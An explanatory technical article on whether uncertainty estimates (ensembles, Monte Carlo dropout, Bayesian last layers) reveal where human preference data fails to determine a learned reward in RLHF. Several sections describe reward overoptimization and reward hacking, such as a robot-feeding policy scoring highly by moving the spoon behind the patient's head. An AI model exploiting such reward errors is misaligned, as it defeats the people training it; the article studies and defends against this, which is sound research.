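# Can uncertainty estimates show where fixed human data stops determining a learned reward?

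## What does it mean for human data to stop determining a reward?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains AI systems on goals that nobody can write down as a formula. People mark which of two outputs they prefer, over many pairs. A reward model, usually a neural network, learns from those marks to give any output a numerical score. A second system, the policy, then learns to produce outputs that score well. Developers have used the method for summarization, question answering and general-purpose assistants, and researchers also study it on simulated robots.

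People have judged only a finite set of outputs, and the policy can produce outputs unlike any of them. The score of such an output depends on how the reward model extrapolates. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate the uncertainty of each score, for instance by training several reward models and comparing their scores (an ensemble), or by keeping a probability distribution over the weights of a reward model's final layer (a Bayesian last layer). They hope the estimated uncertainty will rise where the human data stop determining the score. Whether that hope is reasonable depends a good deal on what "determining" means.

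### From comparisons to scores

Each record in a preference dataset holds a prompt x, the response that an annotator preferred and the response that the annotator rejected. The usual way to turn such records into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. It assumes that each response y has a score r(x, y), and that the chance of an annotator choosing A over B depends only on the gap between their scores:

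P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)). *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, still uses this standard method.

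The formula uses only the difference between two responses' scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding the same number C(x) to the score of every response to a given prompt therefore leaves the fit unchanged. This doesn't affect which response to a prompt scores best, since the order stays the same. It matters when comparing the scores of two separately trained models, which could differ by ten points on a response and still predict the same choice in every comparison. Eisenstein and colleagues remove this ambiguity by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair, which pulls all scores toward zero.

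In a sense, comparisons never determine a reward. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which reward functions remain indistinguishable under various kinds of data, even when the data are unlimited. They also argue that this ambiguity does no harm if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. That seems the right standard here, so the worrying case is when several reward functions fit the data but imply different behavior for the policy.

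### Optimizing a policy against the scores

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The policy draws n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. No weights change. A larger n means a harder search for high scores, and researchers measure how far the search has moved the output distribution by its KL divergence from the starting policy: the average, over responses from the new distribution, of the logarithm of their new probability divided by their old one. For best-of-n sampling the usual formula is

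KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

with natural logarithms, in units called nats. The derivation is short. Order all possible responses from worst to best by score, and let u, between 0 and 1, be a response's place in that order. The best of n draws falls below u with probability u^n, so its density at u is n·u^(n−1), against a density of 1 for a single draw. The KL divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) over winning responses. For winners the average of log u is −1/n, and the formula follows. It gives about 1.8 nats for n = 16, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000.

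The argument assumes that the n draws practically never repeat. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is in general only an upper bound. With two equally likely outputs, the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close to exact for long responses that are each very improbable.

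Reinforcement learning, by contrast, changes the policy's weights. It usually aims to maximize the average learned reward minus λ times the KL divergence from the starting policy. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), works toward that maximum in many small steps. The optimal policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/λ), where r is the response's learned reward, and rescales the results to sum to one. A constant added to every reward for a prompt cancels in the rescaling, so it does no harm here either. But when a response's reward is mistakenly high, its probability grows exponentially with the size of the error.

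### Two rewards that fit the same comparisons

Suppose that every answer in a log of comparisons has one paragraph for each relevant point. If a is the number of relevant points and b is the number of paragraphs, then a = b throughout the log. The annotators care only about relevant points, and the true reward is r = a.

A reward model could just as well learn r = b. For a logged answer with three points and another with one, both reward functions give a gap of 2 and predict that annotators choose the longer answer 88% of the time. The two functions also give matching predictions for every other pair in the log, so they fit the training comparisons equally well, along with any held-out comparisons from the same source. If the policy then produces six paragraphs that make one relevant point and pad the rest, r = a gives this answer 1 and the logged three-point answer 3, while r = b gives them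 6 and 3.

Every mixture w·a + (1 − w)·b fits the log just as well. The padded answer gets 6 − 5w, which is more than 3 whenever w is below 0.6. The log determines the sum of the two weights but not how it is split between them. A million more comparisons of the same kind would not narrow the range of w at all, but a few dozen between padded and unpadded answers would largely determine it.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces small grid-world tasks built around this pattern. In some of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves. In logs where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops, still water predicts success, even though the water would settle wherever the agent stopped.

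Larger reward models behave this way too. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained a reward model on 52,326 comparisons from a simulated task where a robot feeds a patient. The model was 97.6% accurate on held-out comparisons. Nearly all the logged motions approached the mouth from the front, where the signed gap between spoon and mouth predicts preferences as well as the distance does. The model learned the signed gap, which changes sign once the spoon passes the mouth, so it gave even higher scores to a spoon moving behind the patient's head. A policy trained on this learned reward scored 277 on it, while a policy trained on the true reward scored 124. On the true reward, the first policy scored −27 and the second 129.

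Eisenstein and colleagues found that human labels also fail to determine a single reward for language models. They trained 25 reward models per task that differed only in random seeds and had nearly identical accuracy on held-out data. Yet on summarization and assistant dialogue, two models from different pretraining runs ranked different responses highest among the same 16 candidates more than half the time.

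### Three sources of a wrong score

The score in the padding example is wrong because the log contains no evidence about padding. A reward model can make the same mistake for other reasons, and the reason affects what an uncertainty estimate could detect.

Suppose instead that the log contains plenty of padded answers, but hurried annotators mistake length for thoroughness and mark the padded ones as better. The comparisons now determine the reward as r = b. More labels from the same people would only make that result more certain. Held-out accuracy would not reveal the error, because the held-out labels carry the same bias. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) cites a related, older example from robotics, in which a robot hand learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

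Or suppose the log is varied and the labels are careful, but the reward model's only input is the paragraph count. The model then gives any two three-paragraph answers equal scores and predicts a 50% chance that an annotator prefers either one, even if every annotator chooses the same one. No parameter setting fixes this, because the model cannot represent the true reward. Tien and colleagues tested a version of this by hiding reward-relevant features from the reward model, which made such failures worse. In this case, at least, a poor fit on held-out data gives some warning, though the fitting procedure can only treat the unexplained choices as noise.

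Real datasets surely have all three problems, but the remedies differ. Missing evidence requires new comparisons, biased labels require better judges or instructions, and an inadequate model requires a different model. Estimates based on the spread among reward functions compatible with the data are naturally suited only to detecting missing evidence. When biased labels determine the wrong reward, the functions that fit them best will tend to agree on that reward and so show little spread.

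### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and suitable further data could reduce it. Uncertainty about the weight w in the padding example is epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in the judgments, and it remains however much data one collects. Two annotators often disagree about the same pair, and one annotator may choose differently on another day. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts typical agreement among annotators at 60 to 75%.

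A single predicted probability does not show whether people disagree or the data leaves the reward undetermined. A prediction of 50% can mean that people split evenly on a pair and the reward model has learned this from many examples. It can also be the average over reward functions that fit the data equally well but rank the pair in opposite orders. Methods in this field try to detect the second case by estimating the uncertainty of the reward score as well as the probability that people prefer one option.

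Variation in annotators' judgments can provide information about the reward. If annotators always chose the better response, comparisons would reveal only the order of responses. Under Bradley-Terry noise, how often annotators choose the worse response also reveals how far apart the two responses are. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited noisy comparisons therefore leave less ambiguity than unlimited noiseless ones. They add that this depends heavily on the noise having precisely the assumed form, and human error may not have that form.

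Biased labels fit neither category well. The bias does not average out as random variation does, and more data from the same annotators will shrink the estimated epistemic uncertainty without reducing the error.

### The gold-reward simulation

Measuring where a learned reward goes wrong under optimization requires the true quality of a great many responses, and collecting that many human labels costs too much. Gao and colleagues instead simulated the human annotators with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold reward model, and defined its score as the true quality. In each of 100,000 pairs of responses, the one with the higher gold score was marked as preferred. They held back a tenth of these labels for validation and used the rest to train smaller reward models, the proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against each proxy, with best-of-n sampling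 and with reinforcement learning, and tracked both the proxy score and the gold score.

The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it for a while, flattened out, and then fell. This is overoptimization: continued optimization that raises the learned reward while true quality goes down. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and the starting policy at zero, two simple curves fit the gold score:

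Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the size of the proxy and on its training data. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls to zero at twice that d, or four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and its prediction held when they checked it at n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning used far more KL for a comparable change in score, so KL measures optimization reasonably well within one method but poorly across methods. More training comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies hardly beat chance.

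The fall in the gold score means that the proxy's error changes as the policy moves away from its starting point. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, picking high proxy scores would partly pick lucky noise, so the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it would still rise. Gao and colleagues expect the main cause of the fall to be responses outside the proxy's training distribution. In their example, longer answers are better throughout the training data but stop being better past some length. Their experiments do not isolate this cause. The rise and fall can also happen without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied it in methods that train the policy directly on comparisons.

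The simulation cannot include biased labels, because the gold model is right by definition. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. The simulated labels also contain no random variation, which is why Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of them when they repeated the setup. Doing well in such a simulation shows that a method can cope with missing evidence and with a proxy smaller than the gold model it imitates, but not that it can cope with annotators who are consistently wrong.

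Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the turning point depends on the amount of data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. In its theoretical model, each response has an independent, normally distributed true reward. If a response appears in no comparison, its estimated reward stays at the prior mean because the data carry no information about it. The achievable gain then grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. Past K ≈ log M, the data support no further gain from optimization.

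They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As M went from 600 to 300,000, the best gold score reached by best-of-n sampling followed √log M closely (R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy, against 0.571 for growth proportional to M). That five-hundredfold increase in data raises √log M by about 40%. The trend held when a third of the labels were randomly flipped. Plain log M fits the smallest proxy almost as well, so the exact form of the growth is less certain than the fact that it is slow. The independence assumption is also severe, since real reward models do carry information from one response to another, and an uncertainty estimate would have to measure how well they do so.

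### What a detector has to do

A useful detector of where the data stops determining the reward should give high values on responses where the learned reward is wrong and low values where it is right, and this should remain true while a policy is optimized against the reward. A detector that gives high values everywhere would flag every error, but it would also block every improvement. *RewardUQ* therefore favors methods that make many confident predictions that are right and few that are wrong. Each response gets an interval of plausible scores, and a prediction about which of two responses is better counts as confident if their intervals do not overlap.

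Such counts usually come from held-out comparisons, which resemble the training data. The feeding robot's reward model would have looked excellent on these, with 97.6% of its predictions correct, but its serious errors were on motions that hardly occurred in the log until a policy was optimized for high scores. A stricter test therefore takes responses from the policy itself at several stages of optimization, say the winners at n = 1, 16 and 1,000, compares the learned score with the gold score or with fresh human judgments, and checks whether the detector still ranks the inaccurate scores above the accurate ones. Optimization makes this ranking harder because it selects responses for their high learned reward. If a high detector reading lowers that reward, optimization also selects for low readings, including any that are low by mistake.

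## How is uncertainty about a learned reward computed?

Most of these estimates measure how far the scores for one response spread across several reward functions that all fit the comparisons. In the padding example, an ideal collection would contain every mixture of relevant points and paragraphs that fits the log, and its scores for the padded answer would range from 1 to 6. Nobody can list all the reward functions that fit when the reward model is a large neural network, so each method samples or approximates them. The spread then reflects only the differences that the method allows between reward functions.

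### Training the members of an ensemble

A reward model for text usually starts as a pretrained language model. The developer replaces the layer that predicts the next word with a new layer that outputs a single number, then trains the network further on comparisons (fine-tuning). To build an ensemble, the developer repeats part of this process, changing something at random each time.

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) trained each ensemble member on different data. They gave every comparison a weight of either 2 or 0, with equal chances, so each member learned from a different random half of the comparisons. Any two members had about a quarter of the comparisons in common. Each member also got a new final layer with random starting weights, and fine-tuning then adjusted the entire network. If a score depends on a handful of comparisons, it will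 vary between members because some of them never saw those comparisons.

Resampling cannot supply evidence that the log lacks, though. If a = b in every comparison, then a = b in every random half of the log too. For example, a linear reward model might have one weight for points and one for paragraphs, and be trained by plain gradient descent. The two answers in each comparison differ by the same number of points as paragraphs, so training changes both weights equally, and the gap between them keeps its random initial value. The members therefore disagree about the padded answer only because their starting weights differ.

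*RewardUQ* preserves this kind of diversity in its ensembles by adding a training term that pulls each member toward its own random starting weights. Ordinary weight decay instead pulls every member toward zero. In the linear example, it would make the two weights equal in every member, so the members would stop disagreeing without any new evidence.

Coste and colleagues trained all five ensemble members on the full data and changed only the random seed for fine-tuning. The seed set the starting weights of the new final layer and the order of the comparisons. They decided against training each member on a smaller sample because less data makes each member worse.

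An ensemble takes less compute if it repeats only the output layer, or head. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) trains three linear heads together with the network they share. *RewardUQ* freezes the language model and trains 20 small two-layer networks on its output. When the language model is frozen, all the heads receive the same features for a response, meaning the list of numbers z that the last hidden layer outputs, so their predictions can differ only in how they use those features.

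Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lets the earlier layers differ between members without storing a full copy of them for each one. It freezes each large weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer uses W + BA. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and thin matrices of rank 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Each member has its own A and B, together called an adapter. B starts at zero, so no adapter changes the network at first.

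In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that ordinary LoRA ensembles estimated uncertainty poorly, and suspected that the members were too alike. They stacked the members' A matrices into one tall matrix and added a training term that favors a large nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) relative to the matrix's overall size. If two members each have a single row of length 1, this ratio is 1 when the rows are identical and about 1.41 when they are at right angles. The term makes the adapters' weights differ, but this does not guarantee that their scores differ usefully. The loss fits only the members' average score to the human choices, so a single member need not fit them.

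Each ensemble described so far starts from a single pretrained network. Eisenstein and colleagues instead pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Every run had its own starting weights and its own sample of the pretraining text. Fine-tuning one reward model from each run gives a pretrain ensemble, which they found more diverse than an ensemble built from a single pretrained model. A pretrain ensemble takes far more compute to build than the other kinds, although they released all 15 pretrained models.

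### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that sets a random fraction p of a network's activations to zero at every step. Developers normally switch it off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and scores the same response many times, zeroing a different random set of activations each time. It treats the results like scores from an ensemble, so one training run can provide any number of ensemble members. *RewardUQ* uses 20 random sets, applies dropout just before the final layer, and sets p between 1% and 10%. It does this on a policy trained directly on comparisons, which has an implicit reward. Up to a constant for each prompt, that reward is proportional to the logarithm of the response's probability after training divided by its probability before training.

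A linear final layer shows what dropout measures. If the score is θ₁z₁ + θ₂z₂ + …, and the surviving activations are scaled up by 1/(1 − p) as usual, the variance of the score over random deletions is

p/(1 − p) · (θ₁²z₁² + θ₂²z₂² + …)

The number of comparisons does not appear in this formula and affects the variance only through the weights. A feature with a large weight adds a lot of variance even if thousands of comparisons support that weight, and a feature with zero weight adds none even if no comparison ever varied it. Dropout in earlier layers behaves in more complicated ways, but *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) cites evidence that dropout approximates the distribution of plausible weights poorly. Eisenstein and colleagues list dropout among the methods that do not account for distance from the training data.

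### Turning several scores into one

An optimizer needs one number per response. If k members give a response the scores R₁ to R_k, Coste and colleagues consider three ways to combine them:

Mean: R̄ = (R₁ + … + R_k)/k

Minimum: min(R₁, …, R_k)

Mean minus λ times the variance: R̄ − λ · (1/k) Σ (R_i − R̄)²

Here λ is the weight of the uncertainty penalty, not of the KL divergence. The mean gives limited protection, since a single member with a large enough overestimate can raise it. The minimum avoids an overestimate if at least one member does. It also falls further below the mean as the ensemble grows. For normally distributed scores, the average gap is 1.16 standard deviations with five members and 1.87 with 20.

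Eisenstein and colleagues also try the median and the mean minus the standard deviation. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) measures disagreement by the largest gap between any two members' scores. Each member also predicts a variance for each score, and the paper uses the largest of these variances as a second measure, which mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

Suppose five members score three responses to the same prompt, and λ is 0.5, the value Coste and colleagues use for their main results.

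| Response | Members' scores | Mean | Variance | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0, 0.5, 0.3, 0.6, 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.972 | 0.3 | 0.214 |
| B | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.004 | 0.9 | 0.998 |
| C | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.004 | 1.9 | 1.998 |

A policy optimized against the first member alone would choose A. The mean ranks A second, still ahead of B, because the first member's 4.0 outweighs four low scores. The variance penalty lowers A's score by almost a full point, which puts it well below B. Any λ above about 0.1 would put A below B. The minimum gives the same order as the penalty.

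Suppose C is actually bad, perhaps because all five members score padding as if it were thoroughness. C's variance is as small as B's, so each loses 0.002 points and C stays first. No value of λ can move C below B. Using the minimum score fails too, because C's lowest score from any member is 1.9. A's error was detectable because only one member made it, but all five share C's error, so it cancels when their scores are subtracted from one another.

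The right λ also depends on the scale of the scores. If every score in the table were a tenth as large, A's mean would be a tenth as large, but its variance would be a hundredth as large. With the same λ, A would then rank above B again, at 0.110 against 0.100. A penalty based on the standard deviation doesn't have this problem, because the standard deviation scales in proportion to the scores.

### Giving the members a common zero

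These calculations assume that all members' scores share the same zero point, but Bradley-Terry training leaves each member with its own arbitrary constant for each prompt.

Suppose the first member's constant lowers all its scores in the table by 4 points. A's scores are now 0.0, 0.5, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.6, with a variance of only 0.05, while the variances of B and C rise to 2.56. With λ at 0.5, the penalized scores are 0.37 for A, −0.08 for C and −1.08 for B. The penalty now favors the one response that the members really disagree about. The minimum also ranks A first, because the first member gives every response its lowest score, so that member's scores alone determine the order. Only the ranking by mean is unchanged, because all three means fall by 0.8.

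Eisenstein and colleagues add a penalty for this purpose, which can shift the constants without changing the gaps that the comparisons determine. *RewardUQ* includes the same penalty and describes it as a crucial step that people often overlook. But the penalty acts only on training prompts, so on a new prompt each member's constant again depends on how that member extrapolates.

Another fix is to compare score differences instead of raw scores. Subtracting each member's score for a reference response to the same prompt removes the constant. Gleave and Irving compute the variance of the members' predicted probabilities that one summary beats another, and these probabilities also depend only on score differences. But when the differences are large, this variance can be small even if the members disagree about their size. If one member puts a response 5 points ahead and another puts it 10 points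 ahead, their probabilities are 99.3% and just under 100%, so the variance is close to zero.

Raw reward scores can vary widely across an ensemble. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024), ten independently trained reward models scored the same accepted responses, and the median variance exceeded 3.81 on every dataset, with some values as high as 10. Part of this variance may arise because the ensemble loss has no centering term, so each model's scores can be shifted by a different constant. The paper also reports the variance of the gap between the accepted and rejected responses' scores, which these constants don't affect.

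### A distribution over the last layer

A Bayesian last layer needs only one trained reward model. The model's final layer computes the reward r = θᵀz, a weighted sum of the features z. The method keeps the features fixed and infers which weights θ are plausible given the comparisons.

Before seeing any data, assume that each weight is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and precision τ, where precision means one divided by the variance. For comparison i, let dᵢ be the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of θ given the data (the posterior) is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the recorded choices. The negative logarithm of this product, apart from a constant, is

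L(θ) = Σᵢ −log σ(θᵀdᵢ) + (τ/2)‖θ‖²

This is the usual training loss, summed over comparisons, plus weight decay. Ordinary training therefore finds the most probable weights θ̂, and the Bayesian calculation can come afterward. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) calls the approach post hoc for this reason.

The exact posterior has no convenient formula. The Laplace approximation replaces L with a quadratic that has the same minimum and the same curvature there. The slope at the minimum is zero, which leaves

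L(θ) ≈ L(θ̂) + ½(θ − θ̂)ᵀH(θ − θ̂)

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of L at θ̂. The posterior is proportional to e^(−L), and with a quadratic in the exponent this is a normal distribution with mean θ̂ and covariance H⁻¹. Where the loss curves sharply, even a small change in the weights would fit the data much worse, so the distribution is narrow.

To find H, write t = θᵀd for the score gap in one comparison. The first derivative of −log σ(t) with respect to t is σ(t) − 1, and the second is σ(t)(1 − σ(t)). Since t changes with θ at rate d, the comparison adds this second derivative times ddᵀ to the Hessian, and the prior adds τ to each diagonal entry:

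H = Σᵢ wᵢdᵢdᵢᵀ + τI, where wᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the predicted probability of the recorded choice. The weight wᵢ is largest, at 0.25, when pᵢ is 50%, and falls to about 0.01 when pᵢ is 99%. Comparisons with nearly certain outcomes therefore hardly narrow the posterior.

The score r = θᵀz is a weighted sum of normally distributed weights, so it too has a normal distribution, with variance zᵀH⁻¹z. The uncertainty estimate is the standard deviation:

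u(z) = √(zᵀH⁻¹z)

### A case with two features

Take 100 comparisons in which the two responses differ by 1 in the first feature and not at all in the second. Let each have weight 0.2, which corresponds to a prediction of about 72%, and let the prior precision be 1. Every d is (1, 0), so the comparisons add 100 × 0.2 = 20 to the first diagonal entry and nothing anywhere else:

H = diag(21, 1) and H⁻¹ = diag(1/21, 1)

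The uncertainty is √(1/21), or about 0.22, along the first feature, z = (1, 0). Along the second, z = (0, 1), it is 1, the same as before any data. Another 100 comparisons of the same kind would lower the first value to 0.16 and leave the second at 1. Ten comparisons of the same weight that varied the second feature instead would lower the second value to 0.58.

Dropout before the final layer gives the opposite result, with no uncertainty for z = (0, 1). The second feature's most probable weight is zero, because the prior has mean zero and no comparison moves it. Dropping that feature therefore doesn't change the predicted reward.

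In the padding example, the two features, points and paragraphs, always change together in the log. With 100 comparisons that each have d = (1, 1), and the same weights and prior, H has 21 in both diagonal entries and 20 in both others. Its curvature is 41 in the direction where both features grow together, but only 1 in the direction where one grows as the other shrinks. An answer with three points in three paragraphs gets an uncertainty of 0.66, and one with six points in six paragraphs gets 1.3. The padded answer, with one point in six paragraphs, gets 3.6. The uncertainty therefore rises with padding as well as with length, even though the log contains no padded answers.

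### What the features leave out

That result holds only if the features include the number of relevant points. If the last hidden layer encodes only the number of paragraphs, H is the single number 21, and any six-paragraph answer gets an uncertainty of 6/√21, or about 1.3. The padded answer's uncertainty therefore falls from 3.6 to about 1.3, although the log contains no additional evidence about padding.

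This happens in general because the formula's uncertainty depends on a response only through z. Two responses with the same features get the same score and the same uncertainty, even if they differ in other ways, so a property missing from z adds no uncertainty. Real networks have hundreds or thousands of features, and a property may rarely be missing entirely, but one that is only weakly represented adds little uncertainty. If the property changes one feature that doesn't otherwise vary by 0.1 instead of 1, it contributes 0.1 to the standard deviation instead of 1.

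A related estimate makes the omission visible. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, prove that, with high probability,

|true reward − learned reward| ≤ b√(zᵀM⁻¹z) + constant

where b depends on the data and on the chosen level of confidence. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network, along with a technical condition on how it learns. Under these assumptions the true reward is a linear function of the features plus a bounded remainder. Whatever the features cannot express goes into the remainder, and so into the constant, which Zhang and colleagues drop when they compare responses.

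Their matrix M also differs from H because it adds up zzᵀ over all responses in the data, while H adds up ddᵀ over all comparisons. Suppose that in the two-feature case every response has a second feature of 1, and the first feature is ½ for one response in each pair and −½ for the other. The comparisons still contain no evidence about the second feature, so H still gives it an uncertainty of 1. M's entry for that feature is 201, which gives an uncertainty of 0.07 before multiplying by b. M can therefore give a low uncertainty when the data contain similar responses, even if the comparisons don't determine the weights that score them.

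However, H's higher value is not always useful. A feature that depends only on the prompt has the same value for every response to that prompt, so, like the arbitrary constant, it never affects a choice between them. But u(z) still includes the uncertainty about that feature's weight. The uncertainty of the score difference between two responses to the same prompt, √((z − z′)ᵀH⁻¹(z − z′)), excludes it.

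### Costs and fixed parts

The methods differ greatly in how much compute they need, and those that need less generally do so because they keep more of the reward model fixed. In the table, k is the number of members or samples, and a pass means running a response through the network once.

| Method | What varies | What stays the same | Training | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seeds | The whole network, including its pretraining | Architecture and comparisons | k pretraining and k fine-tuning runs | k passes |
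| Data samples | Comparisons, starting weights of the final layer | Pretrained starting point | k fine-tuning runs | k passes |
| Fine-tuning seeds | Starting weights of the final layer, order of the data | Pretrained starting point and comparisons | k fine-tuning runs | k passes |
| LoRA adapters | Small additions to the weight matrices | Pretrained weights | k adapters | k passes, one stored network |
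| Output heads | The head | All earlier layers | One network, k heads | One pass |
| Dropout before the final layer | Which features drop out | All trained weights | One run | One pass, k final layers |
| Bayesian last layer | Final-layer weights | All features | One run, then H | One pass and a matrix product |

Full ensembles are most demanding during reinforcement learning, when all k reward models have to stay in memory and score every sample. Adapters solve the memory problem, but Zhang and colleagues point out that each response still needs a pass for every member. Their own estimate needs about d² multiplications per response, where d is the number of features, because the inverse of M can be computed in advance. With 2,048 features that is about 4 million multiplications, which adds very little to a pass through a network with billions of weights. Sharing the network also saves training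 time. Ahmed and colleagues trained their three-headed model for one pass over the data and each member of the full ensemble for three.

The Laplace approximation could in principle cover every weight in the network, but the number of entries in H is the square of the number of weights, or 10¹⁸ for a billion weights. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, add that the full matrix may have negative curvature in some directions, and then its inverse is not a valid covariance. They apply the approximation only to a final layer of about 512 weights, where they can compute H exactly. H cannot have negative curvature there, because no term wᵢdᵢdᵢᵀ has any and the prior adds positive curvature τ in every direction.

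Even the last-layer version is often simplified. The weights wᵢ depend on the current θ̂, so H must be completely recalculated whenever new comparisons change θ̂. *RewardUQ* leaves the weights out so that new comparisons can simply be added to the existing H. In the two-feature case, this changes 21 to 101 and lowers the first uncertainty from 0.22 to 0.10. The absolute size of these estimates therefore depends partly on choices made for convenience. *RewardUQ* also scales them differently for each method. Its intervals extend 2 standard deviations either side of the score for the ensemble of heads, but only 0.5 for the Bayesian last layer.

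Some methods let earlier layers vary while using less computation. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes one, Laplace-LoRA, which applies the Laplace approximation to adapter weights. Zhou and Biyik instead keep a distribution over a small number of directions in the space of all weights. They train the network briefly, find the main directions in which training moved the weights, and then update the distribution along those directions after each new comparison. Sampling many reward models then takes little computation, but the samples differ only along the chosen directions. In the linear padding example, plain gradient descent moves the weights only along (1, 1), so directions chosen this way would exclude the one that the log does not determine. Zhou and Biyik also describe a version with random directions, which do not depend on the path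 of training.

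## Is the estimated uncertainty high where the reward model is wrong?

A reward model's uncertainty estimates can accurately reflect how often it is wrong without showing which scores are wrong. Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 80% of the predictions made with 80% probability come true. Error detection means that the estimated uncertainty is higher for wrong predictions than for right ones.

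Suppose a reward model gives its favored response an 80% chance in each of 100 comparisons, and annotators choose that response in 80 of them. The predictions are perfectly calibrated. Now suppose the members of an ensemble disagree strongly about 20 of the comparisons, and the reward model is wrong on 4 of those 20 and 16 of the other 80. The error rate is 20% in both groups, so the disagreement doesn't help find the errors.

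These 20 predictions may not have been mistakes. If people choose the favored response 80% of the time in every comparison, the model has nothing left to learn, and the 20 mismatches are aleatoric. But if the true chance is 95% in half of the comparisons and 65% in the other half, every prediction is off by 15 points, even though the average is still 80% and calibration is still perfect. To tell these cases apart, we need the true probability for each comparison, which we can't get from a single human choice.

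Methods that penalize uncertainty depend on it being high where the reward model is wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), which proposes one such method, assumes that the reward's error is no larger than some function of the uncertainty. If that function is small wherever the uncertainty is small, a score with low uncertainty can't be badly wrong, though a score with high uncertainty may still be accurate.

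*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) likewise argues that a variance term helps only if it tracks true epistemic uncertainty, and that Bradley-Terry training damages calibration because a 51% preference and a 99% preference become the same hard label. This is a serious problem if each label records a majority view. But if each label is one person's choice, a 51% preference produces the opposite label 49% of the time, so the two preferences can still be told apart in a large dataset.

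### An ensemble tested on summaries

In 2022, Gleave and Irving examined both properties in reward models for summaries. They had 92,858 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts for training and 50,719 for testing. They also used 2,284 comparisons of news summaries to test the models outside the training distribution. The reward models started as small versions of DeepMind's language model Gopher, with 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Their predictions matched the human choices on the Reddit test set only 61 to 65% of the time, but their predicted probabilities were close to the observed frequencies. Calibration improved with more parameters and more data.

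Gleave and Irving then used the uncertainty for active learning, in which the algorithm chooses the comparisons that people should label. If disagreement shows what the ensemble doesn't know, labels for the comparisons with the most disagreement should teach it more than labels for random ones. The algorithm repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and requested the label of the most promising one, up to a total of 4,096 labels. Gleave and Irving tried three ways of choosing:

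- the comparison with a predicted probability closest to 50%
- the comparison with the highest variance among the members' probabilities
- the comparison with the highest reward according to one randomly picked member (Thompson sampling)

None of them gave significantly better accuracy than random selection.

Choosing comparisons with predictions near 50% can fail even when calibration is perfect, because people may be split on many of them. Choosing by variance among ensemble members should avoid that problem, so its failure needs another explanation. Either the ensemble's uncertainty estimates were poor, or the comparisons were all about equally informative and no selection method could have helped much.

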